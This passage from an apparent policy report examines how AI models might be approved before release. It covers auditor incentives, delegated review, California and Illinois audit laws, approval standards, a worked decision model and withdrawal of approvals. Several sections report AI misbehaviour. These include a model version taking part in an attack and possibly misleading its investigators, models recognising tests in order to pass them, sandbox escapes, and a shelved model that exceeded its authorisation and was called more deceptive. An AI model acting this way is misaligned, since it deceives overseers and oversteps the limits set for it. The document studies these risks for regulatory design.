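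- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and usually a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning, typically within two weeks. The auditors knew that this could happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

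Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced measurements at a sample of plants still under the old rules, so the researchers could compare false reporting between the two groups.

| Outcome | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Dust readings that auditors placed just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that the colleges found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

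Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the dust limit, while the colleges found that 59 percent did. False reports fell by about 80 percent under the new rules but did not disappear. Auditors still reported far more dust readings just below the limit (between 75 and 100 percent of it) than the colleges did.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules. These firms reported more violations at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement can't be explained by better auditors.

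About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than plants under the old rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the estimate for air was too small to distinguish from no change. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference. Capping the highest 1 percent of readings shrank the reduction to 0.11 standard deviations.

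The share of readings within the limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions and many of them stayed above the limit. These plants also risked the harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, over 70 percent of its responses were warnings of closure or orders to cut off the electricity, compared with under 10 percent for readings less than 1.5 times the limit.

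Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They have weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself, because the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules jumped when that part began. They estimate the new system's cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300, but call both figures far from definitive.

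### What the experiment can show about AI

The Gujarat results apply most directly to an auditor who compares a sponsor's test results with its logs. Rechecking should be easier here than in Gujarat, because a factory's emissions change from day to day, while a properly stored log stays the same. If a second team rechecked a random fifth of all audits, an auditor who falsified five would have a 67 percent chance of having at least one of those five rechecked.

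An auditor's judgement of a test plan is much harder to score. A laboratory can measure the dust in exhaust gas, but deciding whether public bug reports are similar enough to a bank's own takes judgement, and two honest auditors may disagree. Paying auditors for agreeing with a second auditor would give them a reason to offer conventional opinions. Accuracy bonuses are therefore better suited to checking records than to judging plans.

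The numbers of auditors and audits are also very different. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, and more wanted to join the experiment than it could use. The researchers could detect false reports partly because thousands of readings showed a suspicious cluster just below the limit. An AI regulator might receive a dozen audits a year, too few for such a pattern to stand out. An AI auditor also needs far longer than a day's visit to understand what it is examining. For complicated clients, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than a year at a time.

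The plants' response depended on the regulator's penalties. Under premarket approval, a regulator could refuse any product that misses its pass mark, so an honest audit would matter to borderline sponsors as well as to the worst ones. Sponsors would also have a stronger motive to corrupt the auditor, because a few weeks' delay to a major model could cost them more than the auditor's annual budget. The experiment is good evidence that the auditor's incentives matter, but its 80 percent reduction can't be used to predict the size of the effect in AI.

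### Three cases of delegated review

Regulators of devices and aircraft have long delegated part of their work to private reviewers. The three cases below differ in who employed the reviewers and how closely the regulator supervised them.

**The FDA's outside reviewers.** Under a 1997 law, the sponsor of an eligible low- or moderate-risk device can hire an accredited private organisation to review its 510(k) application. The sponsor chooses the reviewer and negotiates the fee, which weakens the reviewer's independence. Other safeguards are stronger. The reviewer may not design, make or sell devices, and the FDA can withdraw its accreditation. The reviewer only makes a recommendation, and the FDA has 30 days to decide after receiving it.

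The programme's main problem was that FDA staff often repeated the outside reviews, which reduced the time sponsors could save by using them. In an agreement with the device industry that took effect in 2017, the FDA committed to training and auditing the reviewers better so that it could stop routinely repeating their work. Keeping the final decision protected the agency against a poor reviewer, but it used up much of the staff time the programme was supposed to save. The programme doesn't show how well outside reviewers would handle the most dangerous products, because the law bars them from reviewing those.

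The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants for hundreds of thousands of women, and for years it filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body that PIP had hired, certified the company's quality system. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, so PIP could hide the industrial silicone. During those years TÜV Rheinland did not have the implants tested or examine PIP's purchasing records, which could have revealed the fraud. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010.

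In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that, under the rules of the time, notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or inspect business records unless they had evidence that something was wrong. French courts disagreed for years over whether TÜV Rheinland was liable, until an appeal court in Paris found in 2021 that it had been negligent. Patients had therefore relied on a certificate for years while it was unclear who would be liable if it was wrong.

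The EU began tightening the rules in 2013 and adopted a new Medical Device Regulation in 2017. Notified bodies must now make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years and rotate their assessors. National and European officials jointly assess the notified bodies. A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, which makes it harder to shop for a lenient one, but the manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body. The stricter rules also left too few notified bodies for the work, so in 2023 the EU gave makers of older devices until 2027 or 2028 to obtain new certificates.

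The US aviation regulator, the FAA, lets some Boeing employees approve parts of an aircraft's design on its behalf. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, and FAA officials did not fully understand the change.

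An international panel of aviation authorities reported in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it properly. The panel also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on its employees who acted for the agency. Those employees knew the aircraft well, but Boeing controlled their careers and wanted the aircraft certified on time.

A 2020 law requires the FAA to approve each person a manufacturer selects for this role. It forbids managers to interfere with these employees and gives them FAA advisers to consult. For certain critical features, the FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates anything. Congress still kept delegation because the FAA lacks the staff to examine every part of every aircraft.

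AI auditors could fail in either way. An outside auditor that announces its visits can miss a deception, as TÜV Rheinland did, and an AI developer could hide a bad test series more easily than PIP could hide barrels of silicone. Insiders like Boeing's delegates can see more but are easier to pressure. Embedded evaluators fall between the two, because they see internal records but work for another organisation. They would be easier to pressure if they expected the developer to hire them next.

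### The rules in California and Illinois

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) became law in July 2026. The laws of California and New York rely instead on what developers disclose about their own risk management, according to the law firm Cooley's briefing *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). From 1 January 2028, a frontier developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance with the act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

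The Illinois act is weak on auditor selection, because the developer hires its own auditor and presumably pays it. The act is stronger on publication. LegiScan's summary of the bill, *IL SB0315* (2026), lists requirements for publishing audit results, auditor access and record-keeping. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

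The audit also covers the developer's compliance, not a particular release, so an auditor might find that a company follows its published safety framework without judging whether its newest model should go on sale. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the delay until 2028 gives developers time to fit the new duties into their compliance programmes for California and New York.

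Two California laws from September 2026 do the reverse, regulating auditors without requiring developers to hire them. Under AB 1405, anyone who audits AI controls for compliance with state law must register with California's Government Operations Agency from 2029. Under SB 813, the agency must develop criteria by 2028 for designating some auditors as "independent verification organizations". These auditors must have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The table scores the two laws together, based on the statutes in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and *AB 1405* (2026).

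| Part | California's rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The developer chooses its own auditor | Weak |
| Payment | The developer may pay, at reasonable rates | Weak |
| Terms of pay | A designated organisation may not accept a fee that depends on its results | Strong |
| Other business | Auditors may not have conflicting interests, audit their own work or negotiate for a job with the client during the audit | Fairly strong |
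| Publication | The client receives the report, and neither law requires anyone to publish it | Weak |
| Supervision | The state takes misconduct reports and can remove an auditor, but has no duty to recheck audits | Partial |
| Liability | A violation can lead to removal and referral to the attorney general, but neither law gives victims a special claim against the auditor | Weak |

An auditor must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access it received, and keep its supporting documents for at least ten years. It may not punish employees who report violations to the authorities, or staff an audit with anyone who worked on the same subject for the client in the previous 12 months. But individual auditors can take a job with the client as soon as the audit ends, because lawmakers dropped a 12-month ban that was in an earlier draft.

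Licensed accountants can satisfy most of AB 1405's rules on reports and independence by following their own profession's standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This could bring large accounting firms into the market quickly. These firms have long experience checking internal controls, but much less experience judging whether a model has a hidden dangerous ability.

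The final laws suit that experience because they define an audit as a check of internal controls, processes or systems. An earlier version of SB 813 covered whether the AI system itself met minimum requirements for safety, reliability or security. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed another earlier version, in which a new state commission would have written minimum and advanced standards. A regulator who wanted evidence about a particular model would need a law closer to those drafts.

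California's legislators also changed how much weight a favourable audit carries in court. Under one draft, courts would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if a private body had certified the model, unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive. This is an improvement because a certificate that could protect developers from lawsuits would have given them a strong reason to seek the most lenient certifier.

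### The shortage of auditors and computing power

Independence rules only help if enough qualified people can meet them. Hatheway reports that almost 70 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States go straight into the private sector, which pays more than universities can, and that most researchers able to evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them. A rule against conflicts of interest therefore excludes many of the best candidates. California's 12-month rule is a sensible compromise because it lets a former OpenAI employee audit Anthropic immediately.

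If a thorough audit of one frontier developer took 30 people, auditing five developers would take 150. That is few compared with the developers' own staff, but recruiting and training them could still take years, particularly if each auditor may work for only one developer at a time. Europe's experience with notified bodies suggests that lawmakers should build up this capacity before making audits compulsory.

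Auditors depend more directly on a developer when it supplies their money or computing power. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided for free. The work took six days instead of the planned two. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the agents' messages, although a version of that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote METR's report, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

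The free access does not prove that OpenAI influenced METR's findings, and METR disclosed unflattering ones. But a company that supplies the computing power can refuse it or offer less next time. An auditor could depend less on the model under investigation by having another developer's model, or one with open weights, read the same logs. The auditor could also insert messages with known content to check whether the reading model reports them correctly. People should still read a random sample of the logs.

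Hatheway notes that evaluators without good relations with a developer often cannot get full access to its models and training data. When the developer decides who gets access, an evaluator has to think about how it will react to a harsh report. A law could instead give every appointed auditor a fixed right to access and computing power, and let the regulator settle disputes over how much an audit needs.

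### Who should choose, pay and check

**A central fund** would break the direct financial link between sponsor and auditor. The regulator could collect a levy from developers and pay the auditors itself. A levy of 0.1 percent on a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would raise $10 million, or 25 times the cost of the model access in METR's investigation. But a flat fee like Gujarat's would work badly for unfamiliar problems, because an auditor that had planned for two days would lose money by working for six. The fund should pay for extra work when the regulator agrees it is necessary. Auditors would also still need access to closed models, which only the developer can provide.

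**Assignment by the regulator** would stop developers from searching for a lenient auditor. It is probably the most valuable single change, but it is rare. When Duflo and colleagues published their results, the audited firm hired its auditor directly in every other audit market they knew of. In a small market, the regulator would have few auditors to choose from. If one of four qualified organisations has advised the sponsor and another has no free staff, only two remain. The regulator could assign an auditor for three years, so that the auditor has time to learn the developer's systems, and then require a change.

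Accreditation would keep out incompetent auditors and give the regulator a list to choose from, but it would offer much less protection against dishonesty or neglect. Gujarat's auditors and TÜV Rheinland had official certificates. California's laws rely heavily on registration and designation, and unless the state rechecks audits, it may learn of a bad one only when someone complains.

**Government testers** have no client to please, and a regulator can give them access by law. However, governments have to compete with developers' salaries to hire them, and a government that wants its own companies to succeed could pressure them. The Next Web reports that a European Union scientific panel of 60 independent specialists, established in June 2026, can issue an alert about a general-purpose model that poses a concrete risk across the EU. An alert allows the European Commission to use its investigative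 powers. Hatheway would prefer a network of institutes at universities and non-profits, with their own computing power and a mix of public and philanthropic money.

A government institute such as AISI or CAISI would probably be most useful for rechecking private audits, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. It could recheck a random fifth of them, plus any that looked suspicious, with far fewer people than it would need to do every audit itself. The sponsor would have to preserve the logs and the exact model version after the first auditor leaves, and neither the auditor nor the sponsor should know in advance which audits the institute will choose.

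## How the approval decision is made, timed and reversed

After the auditor reports, an official decides whether the product may go on sale. The law must specify what the sponsor has to show and what the official must do when the evidence leaves doubt.

### Four possible standards

Existing law contains an example of each standard in the table.

| Standard | Where it applies now | What the repair agent's sponsor would have to show |
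|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | Premarket approval of devices | The agent repairs software usefully, and its remaining dangers are acceptable for that purpose |
| Benefits outweigh risks | New drugs, once they are shown to work | The repairs are worth more than the damage the agent will probably do |
| Risk below a fixed ceiling | Aircraft design | The agent reaches an outside system in fewer than 1 in 10 million tasks, however useful it is |
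| No worse than products on sale | 510(k) clearance of devices | The agent fails no more often than a repair agent that is already approved |

The top two rows overlap because FDA rules treat a device as reasonably safe when its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks. The device must also provide a meaningful benefit to a significant share of its users, so one with a tiny benefit and an even smaller risk could still fail.

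Weighing benefits against risks is harder to justify when they fall on different people. A patient who takes a drug gets both, but the repair agent benefits a software firm and may attack a stranger's server. Since 2009, tobacco law has required the FDA to consider the whole population, including people who do not smoke, before it lets a new tobacco product onto the market. An AI law would need similar wording.

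A fixed ceiling on risk protects outsiders better than weighing risks against benefits. Aviation rules require a failure that would destroy an aircraft to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and a manufacturer can't offset a higher risk with cheaper tickets. But a ceiling only works if someone can estimate the risk, and it would allow a useless product if it was safe.

The comparison with products on sale is the easiest to test, and it avoids refusing an agent that is safer than those customers would otherwise use. The danger is that safety declines gradually. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) describes "predicate creep" in the 510(k) system, where successive devices drift away from the use the FDA originally approved. If each new agent may be 10 percent riskier than the one before, the tenth successor may be 2.6 times as risky as the original. Newer agents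 also work for longer without supervision, so each failure may do more damage even if the failure rate stays the same.

A sensible law would probably set a limit on severe dangers to outsiders and weigh benefits against risks for everything else. The limit would apply mainly to frontier models and the weighing mainly to products, because products have an intended use to judge.

### Who has to prove what

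Suppose the repair agent must have a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 tasks, and its sponsor submits 3,000 tests without a failure. Those tests support a rate below about 1 in 1,000, so nobody has shown that the agent is either safe enough or dangerous. The regulator refuses approval if the sponsor bears the burden of proof, but the agent goes on sale if the government has to prove danger, as it did under the drug law of 1906.

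The Ada Lovelace Institute wants developers to bear the burden of proof because most of the technical expertise is in their laboratories. Bearing it also makes them more willing to share that expertise. A former chief counsel of the FDA told the institute that companies have an "interest in educating the FDA about the technology", since they cannot sell a product until the agency understands it.

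No sponsor can prove that a product will never cause harm, so sponsors should have to prove only the specific claims in the test protocol. If the regulator thinks of a new danger after testing has begun, it should have to give some evidence of that danger before demanding more tests. Otherwise an official could postpone any approval indefinitely by repeatedly asking for more tests.

### Whether a model should have to work

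American drug sponsors have had to prove effectiveness since 1962. A patient usually can't tell whether a drug works, and a useless one can take the place of a good one. The same reasoning applies to the repair agent, because a bad repair may look correct to the developer who accepts it. Proving effectiveness would also take fairly little extra work, since the sponsor could use many of the same test tasks for safety and effectiveness.

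The AI Now Institute (2024) considers FDA-style intervention potentially intractable for general-purpose models because nobody can list all the possible harms in advance. It suggests that financial regulators' approach to systemic risk may be a better guide.

Users can judge many of a chatbot's benefits for themselves. Someone who asks for a business letter can quickly tell whether it is good, but can't as easily tell whether legal advice is right. The law could therefore require proof of effectiveness for uses whose results users can't easily check, and whenever a sponsor relies on large benefits to justify a serious risk.

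That proof should reflect ordinary conditions. The Ada Lovelace Institute distinguishes efficacy, the benefit under ideal conditions, from effectiveness, the benefit under average ones. Tests in which rested engineers read every repair carefully would measure the repair agent's efficacy. The product also does not have to outperform a human expert. In one of the institute's examples, software that controls a patient's oxygen does slightly worse than a professional but saves so much staff time that more patients can have the treatment.

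### A worked decision

Some invented numbers show how test results and values combine. Suppose developers submit 1,000 models and 10 percent of them are unsafe. The tests catch 80 percent of the unsafe models and pass 95 percent of the safe ones. Then 20 unsafe models and 855 safe ones pass, and the probability that a model is unsafe although it passed is

20 / (20 + 855) ≈ 2.3 percent.

Whether that is low enough depends on the stakes. Let *B* be the benefit of releasing a safe model, *H* the harm of releasing an unsafe one, and *p* the probability that the model is unsafe. Release does more good than harm on average if (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pH*, which means that

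*p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If an unsafe model does 20 times as much harm as a safe one does good, the limit is 1/21, or 4.8 percent, and the regulator should approve the models that pass. If it does 99 times as much harm, the limit is 1 percent and the regulator should refuse them all. The decision changes when the harm is about 43 times the benefit. An official therefore only needs to judge whether *H* is well above or well below that point, rather than estimate it precisely.

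A second test could make the harder case workable. The figures in the table apply if the second test is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently.

| Policy | Safe models released | Unsafe models released | Net benefit if *H* = 20*B* | Net benefit if *H* = 99*B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 900 | 100 | −1,100*B* | −9,000*B* |
| Approve after one test | 855 | 20 | 455*B* | −1,125*B* |
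| Approve after two tests | 812 | 4 | 732*B* | 416*B* |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the two tests are independent. If the 20 unsafe models passed the first test because they recognised it as a test, they may well recognise the second too, and adding it would hardly improve the result.

More testing also takes time. Suppose a model is useful for 15 months before something better replaces it, and the second test takes three months. The 812 safe models then deliver only 80 percent of their benefit. Even if the delay does not reduce the harm from unsafe models, two tests have a net benefit of 570*B* when *H* is 20*B*. That is down from 732*B* without the delay, but still more than the 455*B* from one test. On these assumptions, the second test stops being worthwhile only if it takes more than about five months.

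Nobody knows what share of frontier models is unsafe, and Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can assign reliable probabilities to the worst harms. The calculation is more useful for products with a record of failures. For frontier models, it can at least make officials state their assumptions so that others can dispute them. The ratio of *H* to *B* is also partly a judgement about whose losses count and how much, which is a reason to consult people outside the industry. For uncertain cases, the Ada Lovelace Institute suggests panels or juries that include members of the public. It also notes that about a quarter of FDA advisory committee members had conflicts of interest over a five-year period.

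### What a veto does to a firm's testing

The example assumes that the approval standard doesn't affect the quality of the AI models submitted, but firms respond to the standard. Carpenter and Ezell claim that firms test more when a regulator sets a higher bar. They base this claim on two mathematical models, one by Daniel Carpenter and Michael Ting (2007) and one by Emeric Henry and Marco Ottaviani (2019).

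To see why, suppose that in the example above the firm keeps the whole benefit *B* as revenue but expects to pay only a tenth of the harm *H*, because many victims never sue. With *H* at 20*B*, the firm's own loss from an unsafe model is 2*B*, so it would release any model that is less than 33 percent likely to be unsafe. It would release a model with a 10 percent chance of being unsafe without testing it. The regulator's limit is 4.8 percent, so the firm would have to pay for tests to show that the risk is below that limit.

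In Carpenter and Ting's model, the firm starts out knowing more about its product than the regulator does, although both see every test result. A strict standard can therefore discourage firms from submitting products they privately doubt, while a lax one attracts such products. If 30 percent of submitted models were unsafe instead of 10 percent, 8.3 percent of those that passed would be unsafe, and approving them would no longer be worthwhile even with *H* at 20*B*.

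Henry and Ottaviani treat testing as a costly attempt to persuade the regulator. The firm pays for evidence bit by bit and stops when approval looks too unlikely to justify the expense. If the regulator approves a product as soon as its benefits exceed the expected harm, the firm has no reason to keep testing. The regulator can get more evidence by committing to a stricter standard in advance, but if the standard is too strict, firms will abandon some products that would have benefited the public.

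The extra testing is more desirable if others can use the results. Carpenter (2024) points out in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that experimental results can be a public good. For instance, a published method for detecting sandbox escapes would help every developer of agents.

These models assume that the regulator can see all the tests. That isn't entirely true even for drugs, since sponsors have some trial records that the FDA lacks, and it is much less true for AI. A developer can run the official test privately every night and start the real one when it is confident of passing. The auditor's comparison of server records with reported tests is therefore important for the developer's incentives as well as for the evidence.

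### Review times and the pace of AI

The FDA has agreed on time goals with the device industry. It aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days, a De Novo request within 150 days, and a premarket approval application within 180 days, or 320 if it consults an advisory committee. Days the sponsor spends answering questions don't count, so the calendar time is often longer.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the leading AI model stays ahead for a median of about seven weeks. A 180-day review would take more than three times as long. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and replaced it as the company's flagship with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. A 180-day review of GPT-6 Astra that started on 3 September would have ended in March 2027.

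The opinion post *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues against approval delays. It says the FDA is too cautious because people blame it when a drug turns out to be harmful, but not for the "invisible graveyard" of patients who died waiting for a good one. The post contrasts the 10 to 15 years a drug typically takes to develop with the 10 to 15 months in which AI models are released and replaced.

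The comparison exaggerates the delay a review would add, because those years are counted from the drug's discovery and the official review takes less than a year. But the point about blame is strong. In the worked example, the regulator refuses 125 models after one test, and 45 of them are safe. Nobody sees those 45 in use, so nobody can point to the benefits lost by refusing them. A regulator could counter the bias somewhat by publishing, with each decision, its own estimate of the benefits lost to delay.

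Because leads are short, each delay also does less harm than it first appears to. Users who can already get a model that is nearly as good lose only the difference while they wait for the new one. The loss is larger when every developer has to wait, because the public is then always several months behind the laboratories, and larger still when a model can do something valuable for the first time.

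Much of the work can happen before the sponsor applies. The FDA discusses protocols with device makers in "pre-submissions", and an AI regulator could similarly agree on the tests with the sponsor while the model is being trained, then read the results as they arrive. Automated tests of the repair agent take days. Adversarial testing by specialists, the audit and the official's judgement would take most of the time, so the number of qualified staff would probably determine the speed of reviews. In the early 2020s, the FDA had about 18,000 employees and a budget of around $8 billion, about half of it from industry fees.

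The law also has to specify what happens when the regulator misses its deadline. If the product is approved automatically, as drugs were after 1938, a sponsor has a reason to submit a dossier too long for the regulator to review in time. If the application simply stays pending, the regulator can avoid a hard decision by doing nothing. A better rule would keep the product off the market but require the regulator to explain the delay publicly and let the sponsor ask a court to set a deadline.

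### Staged, conditional and time-limited approval

An official who has to choose between full release and refusal will sometimes regret either choice. A regulator can partially approve a product in three ways, and can combine them.

**Staged approval** widens access in steps. The repair agent might go to 20 companies for three months, then to 500, and then to anyone who meets the use statement. The sponsor could move to the next step only after the agent had completed an agreed number of real tasks without a serious failure. The FDA similarly permits only small, narrow trials of gene editing because the possible uses are so wide. A small first stage limits harm that grows with the number of users, such as harm from bad repairs. It offers much less protection when a single user could cause a disaster, for example by getting help to make a biological weapon, or when the model itself may break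 out of its environment.

**Conditional approval** lets the sponsor sell the product while it completes further studies or keeps certain safeguards in place. Its weak point is enforcement. In a survey cited by Carpenter and Ezell, drug sponsors had fulfilled only 26 of 85 study commitments after five years. Some of the other studies may have needed more time, but a company already selling its drug has little reason to hurry.

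Under a **time-limited approval**, a product comes off the market unless its sponsor applies for renewal, whereas under an ordinary approval the regulator must act to remove a product whose sponsor has neglected its studies. The European Union, for example, grants some drugs a conditional authorisation that lasts a year and that the company must apply to renew. A year would suit the repair agent. A shorter period might suit a frontier model, but if it were as short as seven weeks, the sponsor would always be applying for renewal.

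### The gates in "Safe before sale"

Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop designed a sequence of approval gates for the Ada Lovelace Institute, based on interviews with 20 experts and on how the FDA regulates the riskiest medical devices. They think a good gate comes after a risk can be identified but before it can spread.

For general-purpose models, the approval decision would come just before other businesses and consumers get access. The developer would submit its internal tests, the results of adversarial testing and a report from outside auditors, and could also try the model on a small scale under the regulator's supervision. Before that stage, it would only have to notify the regulator of large training runs, whereas in Salvador's aviation-based scheme the agency could also forbid them.

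High-risk uses would need a second approval. For example, a company that wanted to use an approved model to run part of an electricity network would also need permission from the energy regulator. This review would be easier because the model had already passed the main one, much as ready-made software is easier to use in a medical device if the FDA has already approved it for that setting. Officials who know the industry would then judge each high-risk use, though many of them would need more money and staff to do so.

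The institute accepts that nobody yet knows what the pass marks for a frontier model should be. It would start with lighter approval requirements and strong duties of disclosure, then set firm thresholds as the regulator learns. This is realistic, but it makes prespecification difficult because the first sponsors could not know exactly what they had to prove. The regulator could reduce this unfairness by agreeing on a protocol with each sponsor before testing, even if the protocols differed between sponsors. It would also need the power to refuse models from the start, because otherwise the approval requirement would only be a disclosure rule.

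### Reports from use

Real use can produce evidence much faster than tests. At a million tasks a month, the repair agent handles about 33,000 a day, more than the sponsor ran in its whole prespecified test. A failure too rare to appear before approval could come to light within a week if someone notices and reports it.

The approval should list the events that the sponsor has to report. For the repair agent, these might include every attempt to leave the sandbox, any accepted repair that opened a security hole, and any use on excluded software. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants reports to cover near misses too, as they do in aviation. An attempt that the sandbox blocked would count as a near miss. The Institute warns that vague rules allow developers to claim they didn't know what to report. But a complete list is impossible, so the Institute would combine clear examples with penalties for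 failing to report a serious event that isn't listed.

Sponsors should not be the only source of information about problems. The institute also proposes duties for companies that build on a model, an easy complaint procedure for users, protection for whistleblowers, and an ombudsman who records harm to anyone affected. The ombudsman matters because the victim of an agent's attack may have no contract with its sponsor and may not know which product was responsible.

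An incident should change the official's estimate of the chance that a model is unsafe. In the worked example, a model that passed one test had a 2.3 percent chance of being unsafe. If it then causes an incident that is four times as likely with an unsafe model as with a safe one, that chance rises to 8.6 percent, well above the 4.8 percent limit. A single incident can therefore justify reopening an approval that was correct when the regulator granted it.

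### Taking an approval back

Withdrawal can be partial or complete. The regulator could order the sponsor to stop new sales, remove a dangerous tool from the agent, return customers to the previous approved version, or shut the product down. A sponsor that runs the agent on its own servers could carry out any of these orders within hours. The Ada Lovelace Institute would also require platforms that host models to help remove harmful ones. A sudden stop could cause damage, since a hospital may by then depend on the agent to maintain its software. The regulator should consider that damage and, before approving an agent, require its sponsor to plan for a sudden stop.

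Drug law shows how slow it can be to withdraw an approval. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. A large follow-up study found no benefit in 2019, the agency proposed withdrawal in 2020, and it withdrew the approval in April 2023, after the company had used its right to a hearing. By then Congress had given the FDA a quicker procedure for withdrawing accelerated approvals and the power to require that the follow-up study be under way before approval.

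US law lets the health secretary suspend a drug's approval before any hearing if the drug is an imminent hazard. Secretaries have hardly ever used this power, and the best-known case is phenformin, a diabetes drug, in 1977. An AI regulator would probably need it more often, because an AI agent can do a great deal of damage during a four-year dispute over its approval. After a suspension, the company should get a hearing within days, and the suspension should expire if the regulator can't justify it.

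### OpenAI's own refusal

Developers already make decisions like these about their own models. OpenAI, for example, cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said on 28 September 2026 that the model was less lazy than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that the model sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe.

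On this account, OpenAI did not let greater usefulness make up for reduced safety. It seems to have applied something close to the "no worse than models on sale" standard, since Jain said the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original report did not name the evaluations.

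Fifty days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release came days before its rival Anthropic was due to go public, and while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI classified the model's cyber risk as "critical" and that it is the company's first public model whose ability to speed up AI development it rated "high". In response, OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters.

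The episode is good evidence that a developer will sometimes decide not to release its own product, and can do so faster than a regulator could. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results, and it could have released the model anyway. Under premarket approval, the regulator could have required OpenAI to run GPT-6.2 Astra on the two evaluations its predecessor did badly on, with the same scoring rules, and could have published both sets of results. The regulator could also have decided whether stricter filters were enough for a model with a critical level of risk.

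### Reasons, publication and appeal

American courts can overturn a government agency's decision if it is arbitrary, so the agency has to explain how the evidence led to it. For the repair agent, a proper refusal would name the claim the sponsor failed to support, the test and the pass mark, and say what further evidence might change the decision. An approval should be just as specific about the remaining risks and any advice the official rejected.

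If the regulator publishes its reasons, other people can check them, and sponsors don't always report those reasons accurately. In 2015 Peter Lurie and colleagues compared 61 letters in which the FDA had declined to approve a drug with the companies' press releases. The press releases contained 14 percent of the statements in the letters. Seven letters reported more deaths among patients who took the drug, and only one of the matching press releases mentioned this. The FDA kept most such letters confidential for decades and began to publish them in large numbers in 2025. An AI regulator would have to remove trade secrets and anything that could help an attacker, such as a working method for getting past a filter, but it could still publish the test, the score and the pass mark.

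The sponsor needs a way to appeal, ideally to scientists who took no part in the decision and then to a court. Judges can decide whether the regulator followed its own rules, but they are poorly placed to decide whether 30,000 tests are enough. Makers of flavoured vaping liquids, which also need FDA permission before sale, argued that the agency had changed its evidence requirements after they applied. The Supreme Court rejected that claim in 2025, after years of litigation. A protocol signed by both sides before testing would make such disputes rarer and easier to settle.

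People who might be harmed by an approval have a harder time challenging it in court than a company has challenging a refusal. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that a group of doctors could not challenge the FDA's rules on the abortion drug mifepristone, because the rules had not injured them. A company whose model is refused can always show lost sales as an injury, while someone who fears a cyberattack usually can't show an injury until the attack happens. An AI law could partly correct this imbalance by letting outsiders submit evidence before the decision and ask for a review when new evidence appears, and by requiring the regulator to answer them in writing.

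## Which laws and bills require approval before release

As of early December 2026, no American law required developers to get approval before releasing a general-purpose AI model. But the US government had forced Anthropic to take its two most advanced models offline for almost three weeks, and several bills and drafts in Congress would let it stop a model in future. The European Union requires some AI systems to be assessed before sale, and China requires providers to register public chatbots before launch.

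The table compares these regimes on four questions. The EU's AI Act has two rows because it treats high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, differently from general-purpose models.

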